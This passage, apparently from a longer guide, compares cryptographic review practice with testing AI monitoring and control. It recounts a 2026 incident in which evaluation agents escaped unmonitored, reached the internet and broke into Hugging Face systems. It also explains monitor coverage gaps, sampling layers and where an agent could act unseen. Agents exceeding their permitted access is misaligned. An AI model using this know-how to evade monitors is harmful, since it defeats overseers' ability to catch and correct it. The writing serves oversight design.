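Bernstein recommends that computers keep using elliptic-curve cryptography alongside ML-KEM, so that an attacker has to break both. The older layer, which he compares to a seat belt, helps even before anyone notices a failure. A company could also run its old monitor alongside a new one for a few months. This takes reviewers' time, and the old monitor may miss the same attacks, so the company should first measure how many attacks get past both.

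In one respect, a company with a broken monitor is better off than one with a broken cipher. Switching to a new cipher doesn't protect old messages, because anyone who recorded them can still decrypt them. If a company kept complete logs of its agents' work, however, it can run the replacement monitor on them and find harmful actions that the old one missed. This won't undo the damage, but it may reveal a compromised server or an altered training run while people can still do something about it.

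## Look for failures outside the tested component

Even a cipher with a large security margin can leak its key. The margin reflects what cryptanalysts can do with the cipher's inputs and outputs, but an attacker may also be able to measure how long a real device takes to respond or how much electricity it draws. Cryptographers call such sources of information *side channels*. They aren't part of the cipher's specification, so a proof or an attack based on the specification doesn't cover them.

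### Timing a secret computation

In 1996, Paul Kocher showed how to recover secret keys from running times alone. RSA and several other public-key systems raise a number to a secret power. The usual program works through the secret exponent one bit at a time. It squares the current number for every bit, and does an extra multiplication if the bit is 1. The time each step takes depends slightly on the numbers involved. For an exponent of $w$ bits, the total time for one message is

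$$T = e + t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_w$$

where $t_i$ is the time for step $i$ and $e$ is measurement error.

Suppose the attacker has timed thousands of messages and already knows the first few bits of the exponent. They guess the next bit, calculate how long the next step would take for each message, and subtract these predictions from the measured times. A right guess removes one source of variation, so the remaining times vary less across messages. If the guess is wrong, the predictions are unrelated to the real times, and subtracting them adds variation. The attacker keeps the guess that leaves less variation and repeats the process for the next bit. A 1,024-bit exponent takes about 2,000 such comparisons, whereas trying every exponent would take $2^{1024}$ attempts.

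Kocher didn't have to factor large numbers, so the evidence that factoring is hard didn't show that RSA's users were safe from him. Three years later, he, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun recovered keys from smart cards by measuring their power consumption. Ordinary servers seemed much safer until 2003, when David Brumley and Dan Boneh extracted a web server's private key by timing its replies over a local network.

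### Two leaks that reviewers missed

NIST knew about timing attacks when it chose AES, and it compared how well the finalists would resist them. Its 2000 report described table lookups as "not vulnerable to timing attacks". That was wrong about how processors behave, and the mistake affected most fast AES software of the time.

Those programs combined each input byte with a key byte and used the result as a position in a table. NIST assumed that reading a table takes the same time at every position. But a processor keeps recently used memory in a small, fast store called the *cache*, and table entries in the cache take less time to read. Timing therefore reveals roughly which entries the program used, and an attacker who knows the input can use them to work out the key.

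On a typical processor, each piece of memory in the cache holds 16 table entries, so the first round of AES leaks four of the eight bits in each of the 16 key bytes. The machine from the earlier examples could search the remaining 64 bits in 18 seconds, but this isn't necessary because the second round leaks them. In 2005, Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer used a program on the same computer to recover the key to an encrypted Linux disk from 65 milliseconds of measurements, an attack that adding rounds to AES would not have stopped.

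A more recent case is KyberSlash, which prompted some of the emergency patches to Kyber's reference code. In places, the code divided a number that depended on the secret key by 3,329. Some processors take longer to divide larger numbers. Bernstein and colleagues recovered keys on two common small processors, within minutes for one version of the flaw and a few hours for the other.

The flaw came to light in late 2023, after Kyber had been under public review for six years. It was easy to overlook because many compilers replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication that always takes the same time, so the same source code could be safe in one product and unsafe in another. Bernstein and colleagues adapted a testing tool to detect this kind of leak and ran it on more than 1,000 cryptographic programs, which was a much better response than fixing Kyber alone.

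An overseer can also fail in ways that no test of its monitor would reveal. The comparison to side-channel attacks is loose, because those take skill, whereas an overseer can fail if nobody turns the monitor on.

### What a control evaluation leaves untested

In their November 2026 proposal for evaluating internal monitoring, monika_j and Hobbhahn set out six claims. The first three are:

- *Coverage*: monitors run in all of the company's internal deployment contexts.
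- *Capability*: if a "rogue internal deployment" occurred, monitors would detect it.
- *Trust*: the monitors are trusted.

The broader aim is to find out whether anyone would notice if an agent subverted a monitor, and whether the company would disclose the incident appropriately. The next table compares these questions, and the need for a timely response, with what a control evaluation usually tests.

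| Claim | What a control evaluation does | Other evidence the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Runs the monitor on every test | A complete list of agent runs to compare with the monitor's records |
| Capability | Tests it against the red team's attack policy | Later searches by other teams |
| Trust | Assumes it | Evidence about the monitor's training and its relation to the agent |
| Timely response | Tests it only if the usual reviewers handle the alerts | Unannounced drills |
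| Disclosure | Does not test it | The company's record with earlier incidents |

A control evaluation therefore mainly tests capability. Even a year of red-teaming the monitor might not show how many of the company's agents it watches.

monika_j and Hobbhahn deliberately leave out containment, such as isolated test environments and systems that block an action before it takes effect. Good containment can make a missed action harmless. Without it, an agent may do its damage before anyone reads the alert.

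### How a 1% miss rate becomes 8%

Suppose the monitor reads 95% of the agent's activity and flags 99% of the harmful actions it reads, and people respond in time to 98% of those flags. If harmful actions are spread across the company's systems in the same way as ordinary ones, the overseer stops

$$0.95 \times 0.99 \times 0.98 \approx 0.92$$

or 92% of them. The overseer as a whole misses about 8%, though the monitor misses only 1%. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, 50 happen where no monitor is running, the monitor misses about 10, and people respond too late to about 19.

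The overseer would still miss 7% with a perfect monitor, but only 3% with the original monitor and full coverage. Full coverage may not cost much. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. At that rate, monitoring the last 5% of activity would add about 1% to the cost of running the agents.

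This calculation requires the company to measure each percentage on the actions that reach that stage. For example, a response rate measured on obvious alerts may be too high for alerts about subtle sabotage. The errors don't have to be independent, as they do in the calculation for three overlapping checks.

The assumption about where harmful actions happen is much weaker. If half of them fall in the unmonitored 5%, the overseer stops only 49% of them. An agent that knew where the monitor wasn't running could do all its damage there, and the 95% coverage would offer no protection.

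### The monitors that were not running in July

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were taking a test of their ability to attack computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company already had monitors that read its models' reasoning. These monitors covered many training runs for its most advanced models and a large majority of internal coding work, but "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding rather than research.

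The agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect the two until 20 July, a day after a security alert about other suspicious activity led it to investigate. By then, Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

OpenAI runs such tests with some safeguards off, so that the results show a model's full ability. That is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but a monitor that only reads the agent's reasoning and raises alerts needn't affect the score. The company could have measured the models' full ability while monitoring them.

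Another missing safeguard was the automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers customers of its coding agent. The reviewer is a second model that checks risky actions before they take effect. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later ran it on recordings of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording tested.

A red team could have tested OpenAI's monitors in June and correctly reported that they worked well on coding agents, but this would have made no difference in July. Apollo Research points out that testing a model shortly before release could not have caught the incident either, because it arose much earlier in development. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

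The agents were in an unmonitored part of the company because OpenAI had put them there, even though it was testing the skills that would make an escape dangerous. A company that can't monitor everything should start with the places where an agent could do the most damage, which may not be where its agents do most of their work.

### Alerts that did not stop the work

OpenAI had earlier warnings from other sources. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and investigators traced the activity to one of the cyber evaluations. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

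A second alert on 5 July led OpenAI to take the affected system offline, remove the agents' access and fix several weaknesses. But the incident-response leaders didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' communication. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI detected the activity in June and early July but didn't respond adequately. Better detection wouldn't have helped much if the staff had again let the work continue.

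OpenAI has since adopted a rule that, after the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. If the alert had counted as severe enough, the new rule would have required a good reason to let it continue.

By August, the company also required monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its more advanced Astra models, the requirement also covers all other tool use. This goes well beyond the evaluation that failed, but coverage now depends on how capable the company judges each model to be. If OpenAI underestimates a new model, that model may go unmonitored too.

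"Monitored" can mean different things. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, an article on the system as of October, describes a first layer of cheap classifiers that decide which activity a more careful reviewer model should read. OpenAI is still studying whether those classifiers detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. If an agent takes 100 harmful actions that the classifiers all miss, there is a 99% chance that the reviewer is sent at least one, but the chance is only 5% if the agent takes a single harmful action. A company that reports full coverage should say which layer checks all activity.

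### Replaying the July incident

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) covers red-teaming, audits of internal activity, and tests of the monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. In one test, the company replayed the recorded activity from July through its expanded system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today, and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that this is the company's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published.

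The replay was worth doing, since a monitor that still missed the July attack would clearly be inadequate. It also supports OpenAI's view that wider coverage could have prevented the breach. But it provides little evidence about how the system would handle a different attack.

During its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. Replaying the July recording therefore tests the monitor on behaviour it was improved to detect, and OpenAI itself warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its monitor has a serious blind spot, and that the replay would reveal only one such blind spot in 20. Passing the test would lower the probability from 50% to about 49%.

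The July agents were also fairly easy for a monitor to catch by reading their reasoning. One wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized". An agent that wanted to deceive its developer would probably be less open, and a recording can't show how such an agent would adapt to the new monitors.

The replay is also a single attack, and the calculation that gave a 1% upper bound after 300 attempts with no misses gives a 95% upper bound after one. The 30 hours are useful only if someone acts on the alert, which a replay doesn't test.

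The September incident is better evidence in this respect because it happened during real work and a person was reviewing the alert within minutes. But the model had again reached the internet from a place that should have been isolated, so it was still fairly similar to the July attack.

### Test the overseer as a whole

A company can test coverage, detection and response together by planting harmless imitations of harmful actions in its agents' runs. It should choose the runs at random from a list of all of them, and the reviewers shouldn't know when a test is coming.

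The list of agent runs must come from a source other than the monitoring system, such as the company's computing bills, because the monitoring system would leave out the runs that nobody monitors. Any run that used computing time but has no monitoring record is a gap in coverage.

Suppose the company plants 200 such actions and people stop 184 of them in time. The overseer's success rate is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 95%. The company can then trace the other 16 to find out whether the monitor wasn't running, failed to flag them or raised alerts that people handled too slowly. This would show it where to spend money. An agent that chose its own targets could still get past the overseer more often than the planted actions did.

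Planted actions are weak evidence for the claim about trust, because a monitor that favoured the agent could still flag any tests it recognised.

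## Decide who may attack and what is published

So far the invented company has organised its own tests, hiring the red team, setting its hours and deciding who reads the report. Customers and regulators have to take the company's word for the miss rate and for how hard the red team tried to raise it. Cryptographers reduce this problem by letting strangers attack their systems and arguing about the results in public.

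### Why strangers attack ciphers

In a cryptographic competition, every entrant publishes a full specification. Bernstein's *Cryptographic competitions* reports that NIST's 2007 call for a new hash function attracted 64 designs from 200 cryptographers, followed by a "tremendous volume" of evaluation. Entrants have a reason to attack each other's designs, since every broken rival improves their own chances. People without an entry can publish a break as a paper and build a career on it. The specification stays fixed during a round, so nobody can avoid an attack by quietly changing the design. Designers and attackers dispute each claim on a public forum, where Anthropic also announced its attack on HAWK.

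Outsiders can even argue about the rules before anyone enters. The organisers of CAESAR, a competition for ciphers that also detect tampering, published five drafts of the call for submissions. The timeline in Cryptographic competitions' *CAESAR* starts with a workshop 20 months before the deadline.

Competitions can still go wrong. The first one produced DES, whose 56-bit key was too short, and officials' years of denying this helped delay stronger ciphers. For SHA-3, NIST required that finding an input to match a given output take up to $2^{512}$ steps. Nobody needs that much security, and the requirement made the winner slower than necessary. Slowness can be a security problem, because people may keep an older function or use nothing. Until 2019, Google exempted Android devices that were slow at AES from its rule requiring encrypted storage.

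Attention is also scarce. If all 200 cryptographers in the SHA-3 competition had spent their time attacking other people's entries, each design would have had about three attackers.

Monitors have almost none of these advantages. Companies keep them private and replace them often, and a tester who beats one may have signed an agreement not to publish. In the summer of 2025, two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results. But they tested publicly released models, not the monitors inside either company.

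A company could recreate some of these conditions by freezing a monitor it has retired, letting outsiders attack it, and paying them for each confirmed miss. The company would first have to check that its current monitor doesn't share the old one's weaknesses, which may be hard if it built both from similar models.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

An episode in late 2026 showed how public checking copes when the attacker is an AI company. On 15 November, the night before a cryptography workshop at MIT, an Anthropic employee posted a 283-page draft in the participants' chat channel and asked them to share it only with close collaborators. According to CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’*, they dropped everything to analyse it overnight. (Other accounts, such as Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*, date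 the sharing to 16 November.)

A Claude research model found a quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's new standards for key agreement and signatures. Anthropic published the attack on 30 November with three other papers on lattices. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also released the main claims in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

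The same day, a new panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), judged that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. Even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break their smallest versions, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026).

The attack is still faster than earlier ones in theory, because its cost grows more slowly as the problem gets bigger. Suppose, with invented formulas, that an old attack on a problem of size $n$ takes $2^{0.3n}$ steps and a new one takes $2^{(\log_2 n)^3}$:

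| Size $n$ | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | $2^{77}$ | $2^{512}$ |
| 4,096 | $2^{1229}$ | $2^{1728}$ |
| 8,192 | $2^{2458}$ | $2^{2197}$ |

The new attack does better only at sizes where both attacks are infeasible. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are even less exposed than this suggests, because they reach higher security levels by using more blocks of size 256, while the attack gains its advantage from larger blocks.

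The panel expects people to improve the attack soon. It advised users to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine schemes based on different mathematics. Anthropic said that the attack lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which both standards use. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits adds in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* that such findings are hard to verify because the machines needed to test them don't exist.

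#### What the panel asked for

The panel also had to interpret failed searches. Anthropic reported no better attacks on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attacks on unstructured lattices, which lack the extra symmetry. Its other papers strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices. In a statement that the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the panel calls all this "meaningful evidence" that systems built on unstructured lattices are secure.

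How meaningful it is to find no attack depends on the search. Claude's first runs against reduced AES found nothing because the model had barely tried. The panel seems to have had this problem in mind when it urged AI laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they devoted to each.

Chris Peikert, one of its members, had similarly asked laboratories ten days earlier to publish failed attacks and give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models. In Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, he argues that not knowing how AI performs against widely used schemes "does real damage" and could lead people to abandon good ones.

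#### Two weeks of rumours

The communication went much worse than the mathematics. While a few experts had the draft, others heard only that Anthropic was holding something important, and some concluded that it had broken RSA. On 29 November, an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the panel's website before the panel had issued any statement. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reported more than 1.9 million views by midday. The engineer then had to explain that the panel was independent and that he wasn't announcing anything.

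The same day, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had received a briefing that included Anthropic's paper, posted a hash of the paper's title. By the next morning, someone had worked out the title. Nobody can reverse a good hash function, but anyone can hash guesses and compare the results, and paper titles are fairly easy to guess.

The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to reassure the public. His complaint is fair. The draft's title already contained the word "galactic", a term for algorithms that are faster only at impractically large sizes, so Anthropic probably knew by mid-November that deployed systems were safe. A short statement saying so would have revealed very little.

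Immediate publication can also cause alarm, but it lets more people check the claim. In April 2024, Yilei Chen publicly claimed a quantum attack on lattice problems that would have been far more damaging. Reviewers found a fatal mistake in eight days, according to Tal Rabin in TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* (2024). Schneier's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) traces the mistake to the ninth step. Two weeks of private review for the 2026 attack wasn't obviously better, though the privacy would have mattered more if that attack had worked on real keys.

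### What outsiders can infer from secret attacks

Companies may publish much less about attacks that do threaten systems in use. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, and they are withholding their methods and exactly when they found the weaknesses. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

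Outsiders can still learn something from how organizations respond. Both companies moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned of a "significant threat". Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. A reader might reasonably suspect that the weaknesses involve elliptic curves and that the companies expect trouble within years rather than days. But outsiders can't estimate how much work an attack takes or check that it exists.

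State agencies have left the public in this position for decades. In 1995, the NSA had NIST replace its two-year-old hash function with SHA-1, which differed by one small operation at each step of preparing the input. The agency mentioned a flaw but didn't explain it. Anyone could infer from the change that the old function was suspect, and in 1998 Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack on it that takes about $2^{61}$ steps instead of $2^{80}$. Similarly, when Biham and Shamir developed their attack on DES, they noticed that the cipher resisted it surprisingly well. IBM's designers later confirmed that they knew the method in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request.

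In those cases, the secret experts made the design stronger, but they probably weakened Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006 using constants the NSA had supplied. A year later, two researchers showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a way to predict the output. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after leaked documents had deepened suspicion that the NSA had done this, and an official advisory committee urged NIST to develop standards through open competitions where appropriate.

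An unexplained change from a trusted expert can therefore fix a weakness or deliberately add one, and outsiders may need years to find out which. Similarly, if a company suddenly replaces its monitor or restricts its agents, people will suspect that a red team found a flaw, but they won't know whether any new monitor is better.

### Two outside researchers at OpenAI

The results of an outside review can also stay mostly private, as they did at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers had access to source code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI issued to them never left the premises.

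METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the two evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers couldn't independently disclose anything it removed. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the pilot wasn't meant to provide full transparency to the public, and METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future reviews.

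METR had managed more that spring, when it assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. That assurance lets readers rely on the conclusions without seeing the redacted text.

Still, the July review is good evidence that the access was useful. If both researchers worked every weekday, they had 32 working days between them, or about 256 hours. They found several new vulnerabilities in that time, so a longer search would probably find more. But they examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. The public has only OpenAI's word that the current system lacks the flaws they found.

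### The terms of four further reviews

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised them "deep access" to models and systems, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment. The access varies considerably in practice.

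| Organisation | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a further test of the monitors still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
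| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that analyse a model's internal workings | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. That is about 17 times the effort of the July review, though the team's work covers much more than monitors. The researchers can speak only to employees OpenAI selects, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), and OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

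The publication terms are better than July's. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's two reports, but it agreed not to do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which lets readers know there is a gap but not what the employee said.

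Critics compare this with the September promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four choices but finds the access nothing like an employee's, and points out that nobody will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. He also worries that staff will be afraid to speak, because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration.

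A company has good reasons to limit what outside reviewers can see, and a narrow review by competent people is better than none. But whoever chooses the questions can avoid those likely to have the worst answers. METR has the best arrangement in this respect, because it can set its own priorities within the training run it examines.

### The case for openness and the case against

Publication lets people without a stake in the result check it. Tramèr and colleagues could retest thirteen image-classifier defences only because the inventors had published enough detail. Publication also saves others from repeating the work. If five companies each spend 600 hours discovering the same weakness, the first could have saved the other four a total of 2,400 hours by publishing it. Publication also puts pressure on companies to repair flaws, since a company can easily postpone repairing a flaw that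 only it knows about.

Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT cryptographer on the panel, goes further, telling NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that strong attempts to break cryptography are the only thing that would make people trust it more. That is nearly right for monitors too, but an attack can increase outsiders' trust only if they hear about it.

The most serious objection to publication is that an untrusted model might read the report. Human attackers read papers about ciphers too, but engineers can replace a weak cipher, while a monitor's replacement may share its weakness. Published methods can also end up in the training data of later agents and might help one that could never have found the flaw itself. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require a company to take this risk, because the company can test its monitor privately against a fully informed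 red team.

Even if the company keeps the report from the public, its coding agents work on its internal systems and may be able to reach a copy stored there more easily than any outsider could. Whatever the company decides to publish, it should store the report where no agent has access and keep it out of training data.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection. AI companies worry that visiting evaluators could pass information to rivals, and a monitor's instructions may well be worth protecting. But a rival would learn little of commercial value from how many attacks the monitor missed or how many hours the red team spent.

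Monitors are replaced often, which supports both sides of the argument over publishing. A detailed report on a monitor that the company replaced in March is of limited use to customers in September, but it is also less dangerous by then and still adds to the record of how often tested monitors fail.

These objections mostly concern methods of attack. They give a company much less reason to hide its claims, its miss rates or the effort behind them.

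### Publish part of the evidence

The company could therefore publish everything about a test except how the attacks worked. Customers would learn the claimed miss rate and false-alarm rate, the hours and models used, and which broad kinds of failure the red team looked for. They could then judge how much a clean result should reassure them, but they would have to trust the company to report the figures honestly.

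A confidential panel could check them. Suppose the company claims a 12% miss rate, and a panel privately runs 100 new attacks from the same attack policy. If the monitor misses 25, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because a monitor with a true miss rate of 12% would miss 25 or more in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. The panel could publish the count without describing the attacks. Its members should be free to choose their own questions and to say publicly when the company refuses a request, as Apollo can. CIRG's members serve in a personal capacity, but a panel testing monitors would need far more cooperation from the company than CIRG's members needed to read a paper.

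Hash functions can help with redactions. When evaluators finish a 61-page report, they can add a long random string to each page and publish the 61 hashes. Without the random strings, someone could guess a page's text and check the guess against its hash, as someone did with the title of the lattice paper. If the company later releases 50 pages with their strings, readers can confirm that nobody has altered those pages and that exactly 11 are missing, though not that the findings are right.

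Full details can follow after a delay. MATZOV, the Israeli army's encryption unit, consulted NIST for months before it released *Improved Dual Lattice Attack* in 2022. The report lowered the estimated security of Kyber and two other lattice schemes below the required level, and other cryptographers could then examine the claim. OpenAI has done something similar with product security. Its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how American government testers privately found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent in July. The vulnerabilities at first seemed useless to attackers but turned out to be exploitable. OpenAI published an outline of the work in September.

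For a monitor, the delay should last until the company has repaired the weakness and an outside team has repeated the old attacks on the replacement. If some still work, the company can keep those methods secret for longer and publish the fact that they work. Before testing starts, the company should also agree with the evaluators on a latest date for releasing the rest, because a company that has just received a bad report can easily find reasons to wait.
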